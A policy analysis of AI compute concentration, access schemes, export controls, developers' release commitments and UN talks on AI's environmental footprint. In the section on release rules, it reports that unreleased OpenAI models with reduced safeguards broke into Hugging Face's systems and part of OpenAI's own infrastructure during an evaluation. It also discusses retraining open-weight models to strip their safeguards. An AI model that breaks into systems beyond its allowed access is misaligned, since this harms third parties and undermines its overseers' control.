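Many of the leading AI developers rent their computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory with 1.0 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million.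 The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Epoch's figures also imply that China, the world's second AI power, had roughly two million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone. Both estimates could be well off, but the gap is evidently small.

### Why public lists miss private clusters

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues base their map of computing power on the November 2025 Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Africa is almost absent from the map. But entering the Top500 is voluntary and requires running a test designed for scientific computing. A company gains little by interrupting commercial work to do this, so the ranking is better evidence about universities and government laboratories than about the companies in the AI race.

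Data compiled from news reports and company announcements miss most of the world's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset now maintained by Epoch, covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, although its compilers believed the distribution between countries was broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures from such data as lower bounds because Chinese operators disclose little.

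Epoch AI's newer estimates include private clusters, but only by inference. It divides Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers by combining Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Converting every chip into H100 equivalents by peak speed also ignores differences in memory and software. Customs records can miss diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. These estimates are good enough to show that computing power is extremely concentrated, but too imprecise for an inspector to check whether a country had exceeded an allocation by 10%.

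Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also use conference papers to gauge who takes part in research. They grouped researchers who published at three leading AI conferences from 2006 to 2025 by the income level of the country where they worked. Low- and middle-income countries are clearly under-represented, and the imbalance has grown in recent years. This is consistent with the view that expensive computing shuts people out, but travel costs, visas and the emigration of researchers also reduce these countries' participation. The World Bank's 2024 classification places China among the upper-middle-income countries, so little can be learned about the poorest countries from a grouping by income.

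### Four kinds of access

A promise of "access to compute" could mean very different things:

| Kind of access | What it allows | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning data centres | Training, running and renting out any model | Suppliers can refuse new chips but cannot easily disable old ones |
| Renting or receiving capacity | Training and running models within the provider's rules | The provider or its government |
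| Using finished models | Building products; with open weights, also modifying the model | The developer or its government, unless the user has downloaded the weights |
| Benefit sharing | Spending income or using services, for example in hospitals | Whoever pays |

OpenAI and Anthropic have built frontier models on rented computing power, so a standard that replaced ownership with rental would not keep new competitors out. It would still leave them dependent on the companies that own the data centres, and on governments that can control access to data centres abroad through those companies. Open weights reduce that dependence, whatever conditions their developers attach, but users still need chips to run them.

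### What the schemes have delivered

Governments have mostly chosen to lend or subsidise computing power. In the United States, a federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing power, data and training. A pilot version opened in January 2024, relying on federal supercomputers and donations from companies. Approved researchers use it free, and by August 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams.

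The NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up an operations centre for it, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier the NSF had launched a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). At the $2 a chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million would rent 50 million chip-hours, enough to train the largest Llama 3.1 model one and a half times. By comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

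Europe has two schemes of very different size. One, the AI factories, combines public supercomputers with support for AI companies. The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025, and start-ups and small companies can use them free for research and innovation. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Scientists in other fields also use it.

The gigafactories are meant to train frontier models, and the original plan called for about 100,000 chips at each. According to Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was still describing them as plans in November 2026, for seven sites at about €30 billion. If each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, all seven sites together would match the computing power OpenAI was using a year earlier.

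The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, aimed to provide India with at least 10,000 chips. By the end of 2025, according to the government, private data centres had agreed to supply more than 38,000 at a subsidised average price of about ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. The total covers all chips on offer, whether or not they are in use. The best-known user is Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up that received 4,096 H100s to build an Indian language model.

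| Scheme | Promised | Delivered | Users and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | $2.6 billion over six years, as recommended | A pilot since 2024; an operations centre and $100 million for hubs announced in 2026 | Researchers and teachers; free |
| AI factories, EU | 19 sites | Supercomputers including JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips | Small companies and researchers; free for research and innovation |
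| Gigafactories, EU | Seven sites | Still planned in November 2026 | Undecided |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 chips | More than 38,000 on offer by the end of 2025 | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies; about 75 cents an hour |

Poorer countries have mainly received promises of funding rather than computing capacity they can use. African governments and their partners announced a $60 billion AI fund in Kigali in April 2025, and in February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion for a global fund to build AI skills, data and affordable computing. Both amounts are fundraising targets.

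A fixed allocation of computing power also shrinks as a share of the world total. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that has 1% of the world's capacity and buys no more would have 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two. An access standard would therefore have to guarantee a share of world capacity or regular renewal of the allocation, which no existing scheme does.

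### The double penalty

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe a double penalty in which poorer countries lack both compute and clean electricity. Richer countries ask them to adopt greener technology, even though many of their people have no reliable power or depend on cheap fossil fuels. As evidence, the paper compares renewable energy capacity across regions and finds that many developing countries cannot yet meet growing demand.

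The argument combines two problems, high-carbon electricity and too little electricity, which don't always occur together in the host countries Hawkins and colleagues surveyed. South Africa burns coal for most of its electricity, so a data centre there would have high emissions under any location-based count. One in Brazil would have low emissions, because most of the country's power comes from hydropower, wind and solar. Ethiopia's electricity is almost entirely renewable, but the obstacle there is a shortage of power, which carbon accounting doesn't measure. Around half of Ethiopians have no electricity, and a large data centre would compete with them for it.

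The penalty for using dirty power is also mostly a prediction so far. No law caps AI emissions, so an African laboratory with money can buy chips and run them on coal power. A cap would impose this penalty, as it did on the Indian laboratory in the Llama example.

Poorer countries could rent computing capacity in places where electricity is clean. That would lower emissions and leave scarce local power for households, but it would give up the control many governments want. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides sovereign AI into data, compute, models and norms, and identifies compute as having the heaviest physical footprint. A country could keep its data and rules under national control, adapt open models to its own languages, and rent compute. An access standard would work against an emissions standard if it focused on owning compute, but need not if it focused on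 renting compute and access to models.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek offers the best test of whether more efficient models widen access, raise total use, or both. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, about an eleventh as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, which they consider comparable. With the 4,096 chips that Sarvam received, the Llama run would take about ten months and the DeepSeek run about four weeks. Neither figure includes earlier experiments. A subsidy that would once have left a developer far behind the leaders could therefore be enough to train a respectable model, so efficiency does widen access, even to training.

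Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that DeepSeek also raised total energy use. Its popularity rose 2,800% after the release, and its success encouraged "reasoning" models, which write out hidden working before they answer. In their example, an 80-token answer needs about 800 tokens of working. Even if the energy per token falls by 90%, they find no net saving, because the 880 tokens use as much energy as 88 did before, slightly more than the 80-token answer alone.

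The evidence for this rebound is weaker than the arithmetic. A surge in one company's popularity includes users who switched from its rivals. The trend towards reasoning also began before DeepSeek's model, since OpenAI's o1 came out four months earlier. World computing capacity was already growing fast before 2025, so its growth since then does not show how much DeepSeek added. Still, greater efficiency did not stop that growth, so more efficient models cannot be relied on to limit emissions.

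DeepSeek may also have brought in more competitors. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues suggest that some countries took it as a sign that sovereign AI was achievable, which could lead to more data centres and models.

### Whether access calms the race

If countries build their own AI mainly because they fear exclusion, guaranteed access should reduce their efforts. They have reason to be afraid. On 12 June 2026 the US government suddenly restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Korea Times' *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* treats this as confirmation that access to frontier models is now a strategic concern. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare, but customers abroad had learned that they could lose a service without warning. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from a workshop held that month, expects countries to seek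 leverage such as critical minerals, cheap energy or large markets to deter others from cutting them off.

Fear of exclusion is only one reason governments invest in their own computing. India's programme and Europe's gigafactory plan both predate the June restrictions, and their governments also want jobs, growth and models in local languages. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce demand for sovereign frontier computing. Such help might satisfy a health ministry but would do less for a government that wants its own AI industry.

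US export controls test the opposite policy of keeping a rival out by denying it chips. They have clearly slowed China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, and that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

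Chips are still smuggled into China despite the controls. Epoch AI built one estimate of smuggling from reports of diverted chips, adjusted for false and missed cases, and another from the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handle. The two estimates overlapped, and combining them gives 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

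Each gap has led to a wider rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into close allies, those under arms embargoes and a large middle group subject to limits. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the administration formally withdrew most of the rule and added controls on rented computing, to stop Chinese companies using data centres in other countries to get round the ban on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

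The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in São Paulo while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for a licence. Intentionally or not, this moves countries towards renting computing power instead of owning it, and gives governments that dislike this dependence another reason to look for chips elsewhere.

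China's behaviour suggests that offering chips would not end the contest either. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) recounts that Reuters found about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had allowed only limited imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would have added nearly a third to China's computing power at the end of 2025. One likely reason for leaving them there is to protect demand for Chinese chips. If so, China is accepting a slower start in exchange for later independence, and a guaranteed allocation from abroad would not change its mind.

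In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Like the United States, China would control the means of building AI while still selling its use. The two governments could therefore agree more easily on access to services than on access to chips, although the events of June showed that access to services can be revoked.

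No government has yet given a rival a dependable supply of computing power, so the effect of doing so is untested. Existing access schemes are domestic and too small to produce an AI leader, though Sarvam's case shows that subsidised chips can be used directly to train a national model. The evidence that denying countries computing power encourages them to build their own is stronger than the evidence that giving them access would stop them.

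### Trading access for restraint

Some proposals would therefore make access conditional. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies lead an agreement whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, keep high-risk AI from non-members, and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Sharing would compensate countries for accepting regulation, and the threat of losing chips and cloud services would discourage them from breaking the rules. The proposal is modelled on the bargain in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

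*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter condition, under which a country could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) puts more weight on the reward. It proposes a joint body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. It also suggests, "more speculatively", that this could reduce instability between competing states.

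Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider sharing resources such as compute, access to AI systems, or part of the financial proceeds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes their suggestion that sharing may also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. That makes an offer more believable, because the giver gains from honouring it. But their definition of benefit sharing includes the means of building a rival, and in the contest model, sharing those means had the opposite effect from sharing income.

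O'Keefe recognises that a country could accept chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. He suggests several forms of sharing, including subsidised use of finished models, capacity reserved for running them, help with local adaptation, and cash. A country that left could not turn most of these into a frontier programme. He also mentions mechanisms built into chips that would block certain uses, but regards them as speculative. The forms of sharing that are safest if a country leaves are also the easiest to withdraw, so the countries receiving them would have to trust the providers. O'Keefe would give recipient countries a leading role in designing the scheme, since many of them feel that the nuclear programmes fell short of their promises.

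The proposal also depends on members needing what the allies control. O'Keefe pointed out in 2024 that China was trying to build an independent chip industry. Epoch's forecast for Huawei suggests that this will take years, so the allies have considerable leverage over China in the meantime. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing may resist that leverage anyway. The threat should work better on countries with no chip industry, but few of them could build a dangerous frontier model in the near future, so their restraint is worth less to the others.

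It is harder to say who would restrain the leader. O'Keefe expects most states to enforce the rules on their own companies, but admits that they may be lenient with national champions or develop frontier systems themselves. Other members could not easily expel the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making chips, so together they would have some power over Washington, but using it would put their alliance at risk. American policy on chip access changed in January 2025, May 2025 and November 2026, so a government deciding whether to give up its own programme in return for access would have to consider whether that access would survive the next change.

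## Rules for releasing models and how developers have kept them

If countries agreed to restraint in exchange for access to compute, they would mostly be agreeing to rules about releasing models. Governments and companies have written several sets of such rules since 2023, and leading developers have repeatedly promised to hold back a dangerous model until they can make it safe. Their record shows how developers treat these promises when a rival is close behind.

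### What a shared release standard would require

A release standard would mainly require testing a model before its release. The developer, and preferably some outsiders, would check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it might act against its operators, and how easily users could get round its safeguards. The developer would publish the results, along with the model's limits and the energy used to train it. It would then open access in stages, starting with a few vetted users, so that it could withdraw the model if something went wrong.

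Open-weight models need separate release conditions because nobody can recall the weights once they are out, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Testing only the original model therefore reveals little about the danger. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The company released the models because the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high risk. A shared standard could require every developer to run the same test.

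A rule that applies only at release may also come too late. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that the models also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

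### What the existing rules bind developers to

| Rule | Who is covered | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (G7, 2023) | Developers that choose to take part | Eleven actions, including testing and public reports on a model's abilities and limits | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | None |
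| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers of general-purpose models that sign | Document the model, including its energy use; for the most capable models, assess severe risks and report to the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
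| US pre-release framework (2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | None stated |

Participants in the Hiroshima code answer an OECD questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. The Seoul commitments come closest to a release standard shared by rivals, because three Chinese companies (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) joined the American ones. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds, so two signatories could test the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it without either violating the commitments.

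The EU code has more force because it offers a way to comply with a law that applies whether or not a company signs. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its public summary under the EU code and the framework that California requires. It is separate from the company's voluntary safety policy, which goes further than the law.

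The American framework began as a voluntary one. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Within weeks the government had shaped the release of two leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the subject of the June ban on foreign users, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of vetted organisations under government pressure. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this arrangement but did not want it to become normal practice.

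Lawfare described the result in October 2026 as a licensing system in practice. The order itself disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute. But companies have complied so far. The framework has delayed access to leading models, which few voluntary codes have done, but other countries could hardly adopt it. Its benchmark is classified, and the administration reportedly finalised the rest in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE also warns that limits on release could lead foreign customers to switch to Chinese developers, the same fear that drives the race.

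The latest set of promises requires less of developers than earlier ones. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

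### How well developers have complied

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework. Researchers led by Lily Stelling scored these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

Other audits check what companies disclose or do against a fixed list. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a point for each of 100 items. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how a website can block it. In the December 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies, which may account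 for some of the fall. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range.

An audit of the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 comes closer to measuring compliance. It scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept each promise. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the audit is stronger evidence that companies disclosed little than that they protected their weights poorly.

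Developers have also published safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians called the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety documentation in August. Such delays matter because a standard that relies on outside scrutiny fails if the scrutiny starts after millions of people have the model.

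Some evidence suggests that testing became shorter as competition grew. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that testers were given days instead of the months they once had. Automation can make a short test as thorough as a long one, but outsiders could not tell whether it had done so in this case.

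Anthropic has published a list of its own lapses. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard for dangerous models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threat lay elsewhere. Both reasons may be good, but under a shared standard Anthropic would have had to persuade someone else of them.

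### What companies promise if a rival does not wait

The most direct evidence about racing is in the clauses where companies say what they will do if others are less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development too.

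Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

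The test of overall risk becomes easier to pass after a rival has acted, since a second dangerous model usually adds less risk than the first. The promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other step by step, but it does not protect the industry from a company without such a clause. If OpenAI's safeguards were at level 10 on some scale and a careless rival's were at 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5, and so could everyone else.

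Critics objected to the exception at once, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the new version was clearer but committed OpenAI to little, because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It was still using the 2025 version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical, for its hacking ability.

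Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

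People close to the policy disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Because both were reading the same public text, their dispute makes it harder for a rival to decide whether to rely on such a promise.

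Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, states the conditions explicitly. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models. The last row is based on what the policy omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
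| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race against a competitor whose safety is poor or unknown | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

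Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its promise is therefore weakest in a close race, the situation Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. But the second row is also a reason to want a shared standard, because trustworthy tests of every leading developer could provide the evidence that would oblige Anthropic to wait. Antitrust law limits how far the companies can arrange such tests among themselves.

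The conditions may not apply for some time. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research appears to have doubled the overall pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework takes a milder form of the same view, saying that its security measures are worth much less if other developers do not adopt them. Companies benefit from blaming competitors for a decision that also saves them money, so their explanations deserve some skepticism. A weaker promise also does not always mean weaker protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added regular reports on overall risk. The clauses therefore show that companies consider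 a unilateral release rule a competitive handicap, but not how often they have lowered safeguards because of it.

### Two developers that slowed down anyway

Both companies have since delayed work without waiting for a rival to do the same. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

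That rise suggests that investors don't always punish caution, although it reflects only one morning's trading in a company that had gone public eleven days earlier. The delays were also short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic is trying out only 14 days on its own. If a new generation took six months, 14 days would be a thirteenth of the cycle and 90 days would be half. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly so that authoritarian states do not "build AI first". Companies seem willing to accept short delays on their own but want longer ones to apply to everyone.

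### Open weights

A release standard conflicts most with wider access over open weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. Europe and the United States are trying to compete. The Next Web reported in late October 2026 that Mistral, a Paris company, had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

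The best argument for open release is that nobody can take the model away. A hospital in Nairobi that downloaded Large 4 could keep using it through a dispute like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5. Researchers without a contract can examine an open model, and small companies can adapt it to a language that the large developers ignore. Restricting release also might not achieve much. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities spread quickly from the leading laboratories, and that trusted defenders need broad access to them. If a dangerous ability will spread within months, withholding it from defenders may do more harm than good.

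Opponents of open release can use the same short delay to argue for caution. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical in September 2026 and added stronger safeguards. If open models trailed by nine months, anyone could download a model with comparable ability by June 2027, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. Defenders can use those months to repair software, and a premature release would permanently take that time away. It could also weaken safeguards elsewhere, because an open-weight model released without comparable protection could trigger the exception that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements. Nobody could withdraw the model, so the reason for lowering them would remain.

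One possible compromise is to judge each release by the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this approach and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. It avoids banning a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. However, it favours whoever releases second, and a series of releases could each pass because they add little risk, while the total risk kept growing.

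A fixed limit avoids this. Developers could publish a model's weights freely if the model stayed below an agreed level of danger even after being deliberately retrained to cause harm. They would offer models above that level only as a monitored service, and countries that relied on the service would need a guarantee that they wouldn't suddenly be cut off. The EU's AI Act already partly follows this approach by exempting open models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. But a fixed limit would have to cover Chinese developers, whose models are the most likely to reach it first.

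## What governments have agreed on AI's footprint and on access

Governments have mostly negotiated over AI's environmental footprint and access to compute separately from rules on model release, at environmental and climate meetings and at AI summits. Every text they have produced is voluntary, and most are weaker or have fewer important signatories than their sponsors wanted.

### Dubai and Paris

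The annual UN climate conferences (COPs), which nearly every country takes part in, have formally addressed the impact of data centres only once, according to *This climate problem isn't on the UN agenda* (Schonhardt, 2026). That was in the agreement reached in Dubai in 2023, where one paragraph on how AI could help find climate solutions ended by noting that AI could also pose "challenges and risks" to the environment. AI for Climate Action, a UN initiative launched the same year, examines both the benefits and the risks but has focused mostly on the benefits.

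Existing climate promises cover data centres to some extent. Kaveh Guilanpour of the think tank Center for Climate and Energy Solutions told Schonhardt that a country may use more energy for data centres but must then cut emissions elsewhere to meet its national target. Such a target works like a loose cap that includes AI. However, countries choose their own targets and are off track to meet them. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has left the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the underlying treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

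The environment was a bigger topic at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They listed wider access and environmental sustainability among their priorities and welcomed a plan for the International Energy Agency to monitor AI's energy use. They did not agree to limit emissions or to share a specific amount of computing power.

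The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even this, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A text with more on security might have won over Britain, but it would probably have been harder for some of the signatories to accept.

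France, ITU and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the summit. Its first members included 11 countries and 37 technology companies. Members promote research and common methods of measurement but have no joint emissions target. Governments, foundations and companies also put an initial $400 million into Current AI, a partnership that funds data and tools in the public interest. This commitment did not include an allocation of compute.

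The coalition did help keep the issue under discussion. Kenya was a founding member, as the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment* notes, and eight months later Kenya took it to the UN Environment Assembly.

### How Kenya's resolution shrank

The UN Environment Assembly is the UN's highest decision-making body on the environment. All 193 member states belong to it, and it meets in Nairobi every two years. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they direct UNEP's work and can start negotiations on a treaty.

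Kenya presented its first draft, titled "Safe, Responsible, and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet", in October 2025 (Capital FM's *Kenya leads global push for safe, sustainable AI with draft resolution*). Kenya wanted global standards to account for the carbon and water footprint of AI infrastructure (Nation's *AI and the Environment*). It also called for coordinated action on "data, compute, talent, and use-cases" so that developing countries could take part (Citizen Digital's *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*). This came closer than any other proposal that governments have formally negotiated to the combination that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recommend, although Kenya's stated aims do not include their argument about an arms race.

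| Subject | In Kenya's proposal or later drafts | In the adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safe, responsible and sustainable AI | Environmental sustainability of AI systems |
| Footprint | Global standards to account for carbon and water | A general appeal to minimise environmental impacts |
| UNEP's study | AI systems "across their lifecycle" | AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts |
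| Access | Coordinated action on data, compute, talent and uses | Partnerships and investment to help developing countries build AI capacity |

The negotiators spent much of their time on energy and water. One draft encouraged countries to make AI infrastructure more water-efficient and to reduce its other effects on water and energy. Many delegates found this too prescriptive for a technology that was still changing, while others replied that the effects were already well documented, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). A smaller group then tried to agree on a paragraph about standards, norms or policies for "end-to-end environmental sustainability", but had still not done so on 10 December, two days before the meeting ended.

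The delegations divided more clearly over the life cycle. Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union wanted UNEP to examine AI systems from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted the reference to the life cycle deleted, and they prevailed. The references to AI's energy and water consumption were also removed.

The resolution nearly failed because of a dispute over funding. Saudi Arabia and Iran argued that funding should go mainly from developed to developing countries, while Britain and the European Union wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise encourages countries to "enhance partnerships" and increase investment, but does not require rich countries to fund anything specific.

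The Assembly adopted the resolution on 12 December. It asked UNEP, if resources allow, to explore AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, publish a report on them and help countries exchange experience voluntarily. The resolution encourages countries to improve their environmental data, but it does not require any government or company to measure or report its own AI emissions.

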